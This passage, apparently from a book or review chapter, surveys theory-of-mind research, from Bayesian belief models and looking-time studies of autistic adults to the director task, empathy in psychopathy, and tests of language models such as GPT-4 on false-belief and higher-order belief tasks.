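Povinelli's problem doesn't arise in the same way for Baker's model, because its designers included a quantity that explicitly represents the agent's beliefs. The model's weakness is that someone has to list the possibilities in advance. The hidden-cart experiment had 24 possible worlds, but an ordinary conversation has far too many to list. Planning well with incomplete information also quickly becomes too hard to compute exactly.

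Some researchers have tried to keep the explicit beliefs and fill in the rest with a *language model*, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to continue text. Cuzzolin describes one such system, which was introduced with a test called MMToM-QA and combines language models with Bayesian reasoning about a person's activity at home.

Suppose a woman opens the fridge, closes it, and walks to a cupboard. In a hybrid system, a language model can turn a description of the scene into a list of objects and places, suggest what she might want and believe, and estimate how likely she would be to go to the cupboard in each case. The program then uses Bayes' rule to combine these estimates, as in the Sally example. If the conclusion is strange, a researcher can check whether the program misjudged what the woman could see, what she wanted, or how she would act, which isn't possible with ToMnet's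 lists of numbers.

*Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for robots and other AI systems that deal with people. It identifies two ways to build hybrids. In one, a neural network proposes an interpretation and a program with explicit rules checks it. In the other, the explicit rules guide the network's further training. The finished network may then no longer contain a separate belief that anyone can inspect, so the doubts about ToMnet apply to it too.

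Bayes' rule also can't correct a bad estimate or supply a possibility that the language model left out. If the model leaves out the possibility that the woman thinks the biscuits are in the cupboard, the program can't conclude that she does. And if the model bases its estimates on familiar phrases in the description rather than on what the woman could see, the program will still produce precise probabilities for her beliefs, but they will be wrong.

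## Using what one knows about another mind

The Bayesian model outputs probabilities for what someone believes and wants. People can work out the same thing and still not use it. They may not think about another person's beliefs until asked, may lose track of them while busy with a task, or may know what someone feels and do nothing about it. Psychologists have found signs of all three failures in people who can attribute the right mental state, though some of the best-known results are weaker than they first seemed.

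### Looking ahead without a question

A child who takes the Sally–Anne task hears a question about Sally, which is a strong hint that Sally's point of view matters. People rarely get such hints in everyday life, so an autistic adult might be able to answer questions about other people's beliefs but seldom think about those beliefs unprompted.

In *Mindblind eyes* (2009), Senju, Southgate and colleagues tested this idea with 19 adults with Asperger syndrome and 17 non-autistic adults. The groups were similar in age, and both averaged an IQ of about 115. They also did about equally well when experimenters asked them questions. All the adults with Asperger syndrome passed both standard false-belief tests, and they averaged 13.2 on the Strange Stories, compared with 13.6 for the other group.

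Everyone then watched some films without dialogue. An actor sat behind a screen with two windows, and there was a box below each window. A puppet hid a ball in one box, both windows lit up, a chime sounded, and the actor reached through the window above the ball. After a few of these films, viewers could tell from the light and the chime that she was about to reach. In the final film, she looked away while the puppet moved the ball to the other box and then removed it altogether. She turned back, and the windows lit up again. An eye tracker recorded where people looked over six seconds, which gave each person a looking score:

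looking score = (time on correct window − time on wrong window) / (time on both windows)

The correct window is the one above the box where the actor thinks the ball is. Scores range from 1 for looking only at that window to −1 for looking only at the other, with 0 indicating no preference. The non-autistic adults averaged 0.42, and the adults with Asperger syndrome averaged −0.001. Thirteen of the 17 non-autistic adults looked at the correct window first, compared with eight of the 19 with Asperger syndrome. Senju and colleagues reported that this difference in first looks was not significant, although the counts put it right at the usual threshold for significance.

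The adults with Asperger syndrome had looked ahead correctly in the earlier films, when the actor knew where the ball was, so they understood what she was doing. They spent less time than the others looking at her face, but this did not predict their scores. Senju and colleagues concluded that these adults did not attribute mental states spontaneously but had learned to reason about them when a task required it. This would explain how someone can pass false-belief tests and still find conversation difficult, since people in conversation aren't asked what the other person believes. *Social cognitive impairment and autism*, a review, reports that the group later extended the test to autistic children aged six to eight and to three-year-olds with an autistic sibling, and that autistic people consistently have difficulty with such tests.

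### Trouble with the looking test

The comparison only works if non-autistic people reliably look at the correct window. Otherwise, an autistic person's score of zero is not a sign of anything unusual. Other laboratories have had trouble getting this result in non-autistic people.

Southgate, Senju and Gergely Csibra had created the films for a 2007 study of 25-month-olds, who looked where the mistaken actor would reach. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (2018), Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues made close copies of the films and showed them to 78 children of that age and 115 adults. They had to exclude 78% of the children and 53% of the adults. Many of those excluded had not anticipated the actor's reach even in the practice films, where she had no false belief, so their behaviour in the final film was hard to interpret.

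Only six of the remaining 17 children looked at the correct window first, but 36 of the 54 adults did, more than chance would predict. However, the adults' average looking score was only 0.19, less than half the 2009 figure and not significantly above zero. Their first-look result also fell just short of significance when Schuwerk and colleagues added back the adults who had failed to look ahead during practice.

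Many other attempts have failed. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, describes a survey of published and unpublished studies in which failures and partial successes outnumbered full replications. Some of the original researchers took part in a large replication that failed, and they now advise against using the films with infants. Evidence that adults automatically track other people's beliefs, even when those beliefs are irrelevant to the task, is also in doubt. *A Second Look at Automatic Theory of Mind* reports 13 experiments on this finding and traces the effect to inconsistent timing of a check on whether participants were paying attention.

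To settle the matter, supporters and critics of the early findings worked together on a project called ManyBabies 2. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis et al., 2025) reports its first results, from 703 adults and 521 toddlers. The researchers made a new animated film in which a bear chases another character through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each of the two lower exits. The character being chased hides in one box, then moves to the other. In the *knowledge* version, the bear sees all this. In the *ignorance* version, it sees the character enter the tunnel but is away for the rest. The bear then enters the tunnel, and viewers have four seconds to look at the exit where they expect it to come out.

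Adults clearly distinguished the two versions. The results in Zimmer's dissertation imply that they spent about 58% of their looking time on the exit next to the hidden character when the bear knew where the character was, and about 38% when it didn't. Toddlers showed the opposite pattern, which nobody had predicted, with about 56% when the bear knew and 66% when it had no way of knowing.

This is the best evidence so far that adults take account of what others know without being prompted to. It does not yet cover false beliefs, because the bear in the ignorance version has no belief about which box to try. A bear that guessed would be right half the time, but adults mostly looked at the wrong exit, as if they expected ignorance to lead to a mistake. They could do this by following a rule that anyone who has not seen something will get it wrong, without representing any particular belief.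 The researchers plan to test true and false beliefs next, using almost the same film.

### Do autistic adults differ?

In 2009, Senju and colleagues showed each person only one test film and did not include a version in which the actor's belief was true. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested another explanation for their result. The actor's turning head might have distracted the non-autistic viewers, so that they missed the ball being moved and looked where they themselves thought it was. Autistic viewers might have been less distracted by the actor and less inclined to predict what she would do.

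Wu, Lim and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *Do autistic adults spontaneously reason about belief?* by showing 32 autistic and 30 non-autistic adults each several films of four kinds. The table gives average looking scores.

| What happens in the film | Non-autistic adults | Autistic adults |
|---|---|---|
| True belief: the actor sees the ball move | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| True belief: the puppet puts the ball back in the same box while she looks away | 0.32 | 0.14 |
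| False belief: the puppet removes the ball while she looks away | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| False belief: the puppet moves the ball to the other box while she looks away | −0.10 | −0.06 |

Heyes's explanation did not fit these results well. Both groups watched the puppet for most of the time it was moving the ball, and autistic adults did predict the actor's reach when her belief was true. As in 2009, the groups did equally well on the Strange Stories.

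In the third row, the non-autistic adults scored significantly above zero and the autistic adults did not. This matches the 2009 result but does not show that the groups differed from each other. In a direct comparison that also included the second row, the overall group difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054) and was no greater for false beliefs than for true ones. The gap in the table is slightly wider for true beliefs. Wu and colleagues conclude that many autistic people struggle to think spontaneously about others' beliefs, but their figures fit at least as well with a small general tendency to look ahead less, whatever the actor believes.

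Experience may also reduce the difference. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which autistic and non-autistic adults differed on their first false-belief film but not on their second, by which time they had seen which window the actor used. The autistic adults may have learned to consider the actor's belief, or they may have learned only which window to watch.

The last row is closest to the original Sally–Anne task, because the ball is still in one of the boxes. Neither group looked towards the box where the actor believed it was, though almost any adult would have given the right answer if asked. Knowing where the ball really was seems to have been enough to stop non-autistic adults from acting on the actor's belief.

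### Reaching for what the speaker cannot see

Something similar happens when adults follow instructions. In the *director task*, two people sit on opposite sides of a grid of compartments containing everyday objects. One of them, the director, tells the other which objects to move. Some compartments are closed on the director's side, so only the listener can see inside. In the best-known version, which Boaz Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr published in 2003, the director worked for the experimenters and read from a script.

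Suppose the director says "move the tape". Both people can see a cassette tape, but only the listener can see a roll of sticky tape. The director must mean the cassette, because she doesn't know about the roll. Yet listeners tried to move the object hidden from the director on 30% of such trials, and 71% of listeners did so at least once in four trials. They never did so when experimenters replaced the hidden object with one that didn't fit the instruction, such as a battery.

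The listeners knew that the director couldn't see into the closed compartments, so their errors came from failing to use that knowledge. In *Reflexively mindblind* (2010), Lin, Keysar and Nicholas Epley took the argument further. They claimed that people automatically interpret what others say from their own point of view, and correct this only with effort. If so, anything that leaves less mental capacity for the correction should make people behave more egocentrically. In one experiment, people with less working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, were less effective at taking the speaker's knowledge into account. In another, people who had to do a second task at the same time were also less effective at this.

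Lin, Keysar and Epley use "mindblind" differently from Baron-Cohen. They use it to describe how most adults behave when they don't make an effort, even though they have a theory of mind. Researchers have since looked for a similar gap in language models between identifying what someone believes and acting on that knowledge.

### What makes the director task hard

Ian Apperly and his colleagues tried to find out which step causes the errors. *Why are there limits on theory of mind use?* (2010) reports three experiments. In the first two, people did not make more errors when they had to switch between perspectives. In the third, one group had to follow instructions according to what the speaker could see, while another followed an arbitrary rule to ignore objects in compartments with a dark background. Both groups had to ignore some objects, but the first group made more mistakes. Apperly and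 his colleagues concluded that adults switch perspectives efficiently but are inefficient at using what someone else knows to interpret what that person says.

Others doubt that people who do well at the task are thinking about the director's mind. In 2015 Idalmis Santiesteban, Heyes and others replaced the director with a picture of a camera. Both autistic and non-autistic adults performed about as well with the camera as with a picture of a person. Santiesteban and her colleagues inferred that people were working out which objects faced which way, without considering anyone's knowledge.

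Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *The director task*, draws a different conclusion from the camera experiment. Participants may have treated the drawing of a person and the camera alike because neither had a mind to consider. She also points out that the task requires people to set aside their knowledge that speakers can refer to things they can't see. In an earlier version from 1977, Robert Krauss and Sam Glucksberg had pairs of ordinary participants give each other instructions, and adults made almost no mistakes.

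Rubio-Fernández tested her suspicion that the task mainly measures *selective attention* with 21 pairs of students, all of them real participants. The listener saw four pictures on a screen, one of them on a grey background, and was told that the director couldn't see that one. Partway through, Rubio-Fernández secretly changed the director's display to include it. The director might now see an orange fish and a blue fish and ask for "the orange fish". The listener, who thought the director could see only one fish, had a reason to wonder why the director had mentioned the colour.

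Sixteen of the 21 listeners said afterwards that they had suspected the director could see the grey square, and all could give examples. To become suspicious, they had to compare what the director said with what she was supposed to know. Four others noticed nothing odd and said they had tried to ignore the grey square. These four used the ideal strategy by the usual standards of the director task, since a listener who ignores hidden objects won't reach for them. But they had thought less about the director's mind than the listeners who kept checking the hidden picture.

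The experiment shows that a good score doesn't require much thought about the speaker, and that looking at a hidden object isn't necessarily egocentric. It explains less about why people in the 2003 study actually reached for the wrong object. Nobody in Rubio-Fernández's study clicked the wrong picture, probably because four pictures are easy to keep track of.

### Were the directors uncooperative?

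Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, attribute listeners' mistakes to the scripted instructions. A real speaker who knows that some objects are hidden from her would choose her words carefully, and might say "cassette tape" to avoid confusion. A listener who expects this has less need to keep checking what the speaker can see. If she then says only "tape", the listener reaches for the hidden roll of tape because it is the more obvious match.

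They tested this by running the task online in two versions. In the first, directors had to send the original wording for the important instructions. In the second, directors could write whatever they liked. Every participant first had to pass a quiz about the rules.

| | Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) | Scripted, online | Unscripted, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners who tried to move the hidden object at least once | 71% | 93% | 61% |
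| Listeners who did so at least twice | 46% | 57% | 32% |
| Share of trials with this error | 30% | 43% | 24% |
| Share of trials with this error when the hidden object didn't fit the instruction | 0% | 2% | 0% |

When directors chose their own words, they were more precise, and errors fell from 43% of trials to 24%. Independent judges rated the scripted descriptions as fitting the hidden object at least as well as the right one, but rated the directors' own descriptions as fitting the right one much better. Many of the remaining errors involved two hairbrushes or two erasers, which were hard to tell apart even with a fuller description. Without those two items, the unscripted error rate was 10%.

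The script therefore accounts for a large part of the problem. Hawkins and Goodman go further and describe the apparent failures as successes, because listeners rely on sophisticated expectations about how speakers behave. That seems too generous. However carelessly the director speaks, she can't be asking for an object she doesn't know about, and a listener who used this fact would never reach for the roll. Listeners may be sensible not to keep track of what a speaker can see when they expect her to speak carefully, but they are still not using what they know.

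Lin, Keysar and Epley's claim about mindblindness seems to conflict with the evidence from ManyBabies 2 that adults keep track of what others know without being prompted. Both could be right if people readily track what others know when they have nothing else to do, but often fail to use that information when their own knowledge suggests a different answer. The films in which the ball stayed in the other box fit this explanation. Calling people mindblind by default overstates how general the failure is, since listeners in the 2003 study avoided the hidden object on 70% of trials.

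### Feeling the right thing

A listener who picks up the cassette has done all that the situation requires, but when someone is upset, working out what they feel is only part of what is expected. From 2002, Baron-Cohen extended his theory of mindblindness to include the emotional response, and called the whole process *empathizing*. It consists of attributing a mental state to someone and reacting to it with an appropriate emotion. Psychologists often call these two components *cognitive empathy* and *affective empathy*.

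For example, a man is about to bite into a cake that looks fresh but is stale. An onlooker uses cognitive empathy if she realises that he believes the cake is fresh and that he will be disappointed. If she also feels sorry for him, she uses affective empathy, though her feeling doesn't have to match his. A rival who was pleased would have understood the man just as well, but would have reacted inappropriately.

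People can't feel sorry about a disappointment they haven't noticed, so to measure affective empathy fairly, an experimenter must make sure participants know what the other person feels. This matters for Baron-Cohen's claims. In 2005 he and his colleagues listed showing concern at another person's pain among autistic people's difficulties, but he now calls it a myth that autistic people lack empathy.

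Simon Baron-Cohen contrasts autism with psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation and lack of remorse. In his 2011 book *Zero Degrees of Empathy*, he argued that psychopaths have good cognitive empathy, which helps them deceive people, but little affective empathy. In his account, autistic people have the opposite profile, with difficulty reading others but normal concern for them.

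Several experiments support this. In the 1990s James Blair and his colleagues found that psychopathic prisoners did as well as other prisoners on the Strange Stories, but sweated less when shown pictures of people in distress, a sign of a weaker emotional response. When Blair showed similar pictures to autistic children, they responded to distress like other children. In 2010 Alice Jones and others directly compared boys with psychopathic tendencies and autistic boys. Those with psychopathic tendencies could take another person's perspective but reported caring less about the victims of aggression. The autistic boys had more trouble taking another person's perspective but reported as much concern as the comparison group.

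The evidence is less clear for spontaneous perspective-taking. In 2018 Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers showed male prisoners a picture of a figure in a room with dots on the walls. People usually take longer to say how many dots they can see when the figure can see a different number, as though they can't help taking its point of view. This delay was smaller in men with more psychopathic traits, although they could say what the figure saw when asked. If the usual interpretation of the task is right, psychopathic people attribute mental states more readily on request than spontaneously, which is how Senju and colleagues described adults with Asperger syndrome.

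That interpretation is doubtful, however. The figure may only draw people's attention to one side of the room. In other experiments of this general kind, researchers used clear and opaque goggles to vary what could be seen and found no evidence that people automatically tracked it.

The affective half of the contrast has a similar complication. In 2013 Harma Meffert and others scanned the brains of psychopathic offenders as they watched films of hands touching affectionately or painfully. Brain regions involved in having such experiences oneself responded less in the offenders than in other men. The difference shrank when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, so the offenders may have been able to respond but not inclined to. Baron-Cohen's contrast is useful for separating two abilities, but it doesn't address whether people use either one without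 being prompted.

### Planning to change a mind

People also use their understanding of other minds to influence them. In *Planning with Theory of Mind* (2022), Mark Ho, Rebecca Saxe and Fiery Cushman argued that psychologists had focused too much on prediction. Teachers, friends and liars want to change what someone thinks, feels or does. To choose how, they need a *causal model* of that person's mind, which represents what causes beliefs and emotions and what those cause in turn.

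The Bayesian model can serve this purpose. An observer who is considering some action of his own can estimate its value as follows:

value of acting = sum of P(belief | his action) × P(her action | belief, desire) × value of her action to him

The sum covers every belief Sally might end up with and everything she might then do. The observer, who knows that Anne moved the marble to the box, estimated a 0.90 chance that Sally was wrong about where it was and a 0.88 chance that she would look where she believed it was. If he says nothing, she has about a 0.20 chance of looking in the box. Suppose he wants her to find the marble and thinks there is a 0.95 chance she will believe him if he tells her where it is. If he tells her, the probability that she has the right belief is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.955, and her chance of looking in the box rises to about 0.85.

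He could also put the marble back in the basket without telling her. She would then find it with a probability of about 0.80, and he would not have to change her beliefs. If he wanted to keep the marble from her, he would neither tell her nor move it back. If he wrongly assumed that she had seen Anne move it, he would expect her to find it anyway and see little point in telling her. A mistake about someone's beliefs can therefore lead to a bad plan even if the planning is perfect.

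Planning also requires more of the model than prediction does. Suppose a colleague scowls whenever a meeting runs late. She may be hungry, or she may be worried about missing her train. Both explanations predict the next scowl equally well, but offering her food will help only if she is hungry. Someone who has noticed only that she scowls when meetings run late can't tell whether to offer her food or a lift.

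Ho, Saxe and Cushman contrast this kind of planning with two simpler ways to influence people: learning statistical patterns in their behaviour and repeating whatever has worked before. A toddler may discover that crying brings her father without knowing why. These methods work well in familiar situations but offer little guidance in new ones. A causal model lets a person work backwards from the result they want. A friend may be terrified of an exam because she believes she needs to get almost everything right. Someone who realises this can look up the pass mark and tell her that it is 50%, even if they have never calmed anyone that way.

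It is hard to show that a particular person has planned in this way, because habit can often produce the same behaviour. The two-year-olds who told a parent where a toy was when the parent hadn't seen it put there may have wanted to supply the missing information, or they may have learned that adults who have been out of the room need more help. A convincing test would require someone to choose an intervention that they had never used or seen, and that would work only if the other person had a certain belief. Some researchers now test language models in this way, using persuasion games.

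Good planning doesn't depend on affective empathy either. A fraudster who knows that a widow is lonely can work out what to say to win her trust, using the same causal model as a friend who wants to comfort her. A friend who feels for her but misjudges what is making her unhappy may say the wrong thing.

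## Can language models attribute beliefs?

To persuade or comfort someone, a language model first has to get that person's beliefs right. Researchers began by testing this step on its own, with stories like those psychologists had used with children. In 2023 some results suggested that the best models attributed beliefs about as well as a six-year-old, but others, sometimes from the same models, suggested that the models had only learned how such stories usually end.

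### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested several language models on 40 false-belief tasks. The first version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, solved about 40%, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%. Kosinski suggested that the ability might be a by-product of learning language. Text is full of characters who are wrong about something, so a system trained to predict the next word would do better if it kept track of what each character believed.

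But a model could pass many of these tasks by assuming that the main character is always mistaken. Kosinski therefore revised the stories and added controls in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023). Half of the new tasks are Sally–Anne stories, in which someone moves an object. The other half use a misleading label. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and Sam reads the label without looking inside.

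The model then has to continue two unfinished sentences. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of something, which checks whether the model has followed the story. In the second, she phones a friend to say she has found a bag full of something, which tests what belief the model attributes to her. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, continued the first sentence with "popcorn" and the second with "chocolate" in all 1,000 attempts at each.

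Each story also had three control versions in which Sam's belief is true. The last two columns of the table show how a model would score if it always named what was on the label, or always named what was in the bag.

| Version | What Sam does | What she should believe is in the bag | Always name the label | Always name the contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Reads the label "chocolate" | Chocolate | Right | Wrong |
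| Open container | Looks inside, then reads the label "chocolate" | Popcorn | Wrong | Right |
| Correct label | Reads the label "popcorn" | Popcorn | Right | Right |
| Informed | Reads the label "chocolate", but believes a cousin who tells her it is wrong | Popcorn | Wrong | Right |

Neither shortcut works for all four versions. Kosinski also swapped the popcorn and the chocolate in each version, to catch models that preferred one word. To solve a task, a model had to complete both sentences correctly in all eight stories, 16 in total. A model that picked one of the two words at random each time would solve a task about once in 65,000 attempts.

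By this rule, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, including 90% of those with labels and 60% of those with moved objects. Kosinski found that the overall figure matched the average for six-year-olds in Wellman, Cross and Watson's pooled results. The comparison is rough, but if anything it understates GPT-4's performance relative to children's, because researchers seldom mark children so strictly.

The controls made a much bigger difference for a GPT-3.5 model from November 2022, which solved 60% of the revised tasks without them and 20% with them. So in two thirds of the tasks it had apparently solved, it made at least one mistake when the character's belief was true.

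### Making the bag transparent

The psychologist Tomer Ullman had already found similar mistakes in the same GPT-3.5 model when he made small changes to two of Kosinski's original stories (*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, 2023). In one version, he added that the popcorn bag was transparent. Sam still reads the label, but she can see the popcorn, so she has no reason to think the bag contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 nevertheless gave "chocolate" a 95% probability as what she believed was in it.

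Ullman also had the model complete a sentence about what Sam, who is delighted with her find, loves eating. This time it favoured "popcorn", by 58% to 36%. The two answers are inconsistent, since someone who thinks she has found chocolate has no reason to be delighted about popcorn. An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported that the model favoured "chocolate" here too, and he later traced the difference to an extra space in his prompt. If one space can reverse the answer, the model's choice probably didn't depend on a stable representation of what Sam believed.

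The table lists all eight of his alterations, with the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong belief. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box.

| Story | Alteration | Probability of the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn bag | The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Popcorn bag | Sam can't read | 98% |
| Popcorn bag | A friend she believes has told her what is inside | 97% |
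| Popcorn bag | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Moved cat | The containers are transparent | 94% |
| Moved cat | The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Moved cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
| Moved cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Kosinski objected that a few failures on two stories don't show how often a model fails. Ullman thought averages were the wrong way to judge a model. If a machine answers a hundred simple multiplication questions correctly but can't multiply 213 by 261, it has probably memorised the answers rather than learned to multiply. For GPT-3.5, Kosinski's own controls support Ullman, because they show the same weakness across many more stories.

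Ullman's argument assumes that people find the altered stories easy. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tested this with 757 people, who also failed half of the alterations. Some of the stories are easy to misread. For instance, the story with Mark's phone call still ends by saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. A wrong answer about one of these stories is therefore weaker evidence against a model than it first appears.

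Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested 15 models on six kinds of social reasoning in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's hints. They also applied Ullman's alterations to all of Kosinski's original stories where they would fit. GPT-4 got 97.5% of the belief questions right on the original moved-object stories. It got none right when the containers were transparent or when the object was on them instead of in them.

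An older OpenAI model, davinci-002, had scored 67% and 71% on these two alterations, so the newer model did much worse on them, despite being nearly perfect on the originals. The question set was small, with 73 questions for all versions of the moved-object story, but a drop to zero is hard to attribute to chance.

Shapira and colleagues suggest several reasons for the drop. Writers rarely mention that someone believes what is plainly true, so a model trained on their text may be biased towards surprising continuations. Developers also train newer models to be helpful, which may lead those models to treat every detail as relevant, including a label that no longer matters.

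Alternatively, the models' mistakes may have been mainly about transparency rather than belief. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container stories a little at a time to test separate explanations. They concluded that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees into a transparent container recognises what is in it. In the Bayesian model, this is an error about which beliefs a situation produces.

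That makes the failures weaker evidence against belief attribution, since a model could handle beliefs correctly and still get the properties of plastic wrong. But Baron-Cohen counted the rule that seeing leads to knowing as part of a theory of mind, so a model that can't apply this rule to a clear plastic bag has a gap in its understanding of minds too.

### Tests that appear in the training text

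According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the story of Maxi and his chocolate appears widely online with the correct answers, so most models have probably trained on it. Researchers call this problem *contamination*. A model that has memorised a story can give the right answer without working out what anyone in it believes.

New stories prevent this kind of memorisation. A research assistant who didn't know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote the original versions of Kosinski's stories in August 2021, and he reports that the models he tested had trained only on data from before September of that year. But a model may also have learned the usual pattern, in which someone puts an object away and leaves, someone else moves it, and the correct answer is the place where the first person put it. New names and objects don't change that pattern. Shapira and colleagues point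 out that Kosinski's story about a beer bottle labelled "wine" matches his story about a hard drive of audio files labelled "video files" almost phrase by phrase.

True-belief controls are a better defence, because a model that applies the usual pattern will fail them. GPT-4's success on most of Kosinski's tasks therefore can't come from the simplest version of the pattern. It could still come from a more elaborate one, such as "name the label unless the character opens the container or someone tells her what is inside". Povinelli's problem with chimpanzees is similar, but a language model, unlike a chimpanzee, has trained on thousands of stories about what others think and could have learned such a rule from them.

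Developers sometimes train models on the tests. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on test data from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests. Shapira and colleagues took one of their six tasks from BIG-bench. They also found that models did best on the oldest tests. Models may have had more chances to train on those, but researchers have also made newer tests harder as models improved.

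Ullman expected his own paper to make models even harder to test, because developers can train them on published alterations. A later model that gives the right answer about a transparent bag might have learned it from the many discussions of why GPT-3.5 got it wrong.

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to the journal that had published Kosinski's final version, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argued that newer models' scores had jumped so suddenly that developers had probably trained or engineered them to solve such tasks. They proposed testing this with a transparent container. A model explicitly trained on these tasks should attribute a false belief to a character whenever the story looks familiar, even if the character can see what is inside.

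Shapira and colleagues' results with GPT-4 fit that prediction closely. The jump in scores is weaker evidence, since the same models were improving at many other things. GPT-4 did not attribute false beliefs in every case, or it would have failed Kosinski's controls.

Kosinski had already answered part of the objection. He did not claim that theory of mind would appear in a model that had read nothing about minds, and children also seem to learn from stories and conversations about what people think. On this view, exposure to similar stories is a problem only if what the model learned from them doesn't carry over to unfamiliar cases. Shapira and colleagues replied to an earlier version of his paper that without access to the training data, which OpenAI has not published, no one can say what emerged spontaneously.

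### The friend who disliked the curtains

Strachan and colleagues used a wider range of tests. They compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with 250 people on tests of false beliefs, irony, hints and faux pas, and on the Strange Stories. Each model took each test 15 times, in separate chats. The table shows how the models did relative to people.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
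| False belief | About the same | About the same | About the same |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hints | Better | About the same | Worse |
| Strange Stories | Better | About the same | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Much worse | Better |

People and models all scored close to perfect on the false-belief test. Strachan and colleagues also wrote new items for every test except irony, which used unpublished material. GPT-4 did about as well on the new items as on the old ones, so memorised answers can't explain its scores, although the new items followed the same logic.

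The faux pas results were the strangest, because the model that was weakest overall scored highest. In one story, Lisa insults her friend Jill's new curtains, and the key question is whether Lisa knew they were new. The expected answer is no. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but usually answered that the story didn't make clear whether Lisa knew. Of the 349 wrong answers from the two GPT models, only two were that the speaker had known.

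Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have been unable to infer what Lisa knew. It might have generated the right conclusion along with others but been unable to choose between them. Or it might have judged the right conclusion most likely but avoided committing to it without proof. They tested these explanations by asking whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then gave the expected answer every time, which supports the third explanation.

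That result alone could be misleading, because "didn't know" was the right answer to every story. So Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, suggested that they did, or suggested neither. They gave these to the models and to 900 more people. GPT-4's answers shifted with the evidence in the same directions as people's. LLaMA2-70B didn't distinguish between the version in which the speaker seemed to know and the neutral one. Its excellent score on the original test probably came from a bias towards answering "didn't know".

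Even when asked about likelihood, GPT-4 declined to choose in 47% of neutral stories, compared with 9% for people. Strachan and colleagues call this caution "hyperconservative" and suspect that it results from training meant to stop models from making things up. But being unsure seems reasonable in the neutral stories, and even readers of the original story aren't told what Lisa knew. A person who gave GPT-4's answer would lose marks for not committing to a guess, even if they understood Lisa.

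### Beliefs inside other beliefs

Following what Sally believes is easier than following what Anne thinks Sally believes, and adults can follow even longer chains. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote seven short stories about subjects such as workplace rivalry and marital infidelity, each with true-or-false statements about what the characters thought and felt. They tested language models in 2023 and early 2024. They count every mental state, including the thinker's own, so "I think you believe" is order 2, and their order numbers are about one higher than those usually used for false-belief tasks.

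| Order | People | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM (Google) | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| 3 | 93% | 95% | 95% | 52% |
| 4 | 82% | 73% | 79% | 57% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% | 77% | 59% |
| 6 | 82% | 93% | 71% | 41% |
| All | 90% | 89% | 84% | 52% |

GPT-4 did about as well as people overall, while GPT-3.5 did no better than chance. At order 6, GPT-4 scored 93% and people scored 82%, a gap of six answers out of 56. Street and colleagues found no significant difference there, so their test does not support their claim that GPT-4 exceeded adult performance at that order. The only order at which GPT-4 and people differed significantly was order 5, where people did better.

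The test also had only 14 different statements at each order, which each model saw in four formats. Both people and GPT-4 did worse at order 4 than at order 5, so the wording of particular statements may have mattered as much as the number of minds involved. More than 29,000 people took part, but each judged only one statement, and the researchers counted a statement as correct if most people got it right. They were therefore comparing GPT-4 with a majority vote, which is usually more accurate than one person.

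More recent models can get perfect scores on this kind of problem, at least with help. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models on Hi-ToM, which asks about up to four levels of belief, such as where Elizabeth thinks Isabella thinks Jacob thinks an object is. Their method, RecToM, makes a model build each character's version of events from the previous character's version. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model Qwen3.5 both scored 100%.

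The case in which Sally secretly watches through the window shows how this works. Suppose the question is where Anne thinks Sally will look for the marble. The model would go through these steps:

1. List everything that happens: Sally puts the marble in the basket and leaves, Anne moves it to the box, and Sally sees this through the window.
2. Make Anne's version by removing what Anne didn't notice, which is Sally at the window.
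3. Make Sally's version *from Anne's version*. Here Sally is away when the marble moves, so the move is removed and her earlier belief stays in place.
4. Ask where the marble is in this last version. It is in the basket.

If the model built Sally's version directly from the full list, it would include what she saw through the window, and the answer would be the box. That is what Sally really believes, but not what Anne thinks she believes. The method keeps one belief inside another, much as Leslie's quotation marks do. By the last step, the question is only about where an object is.

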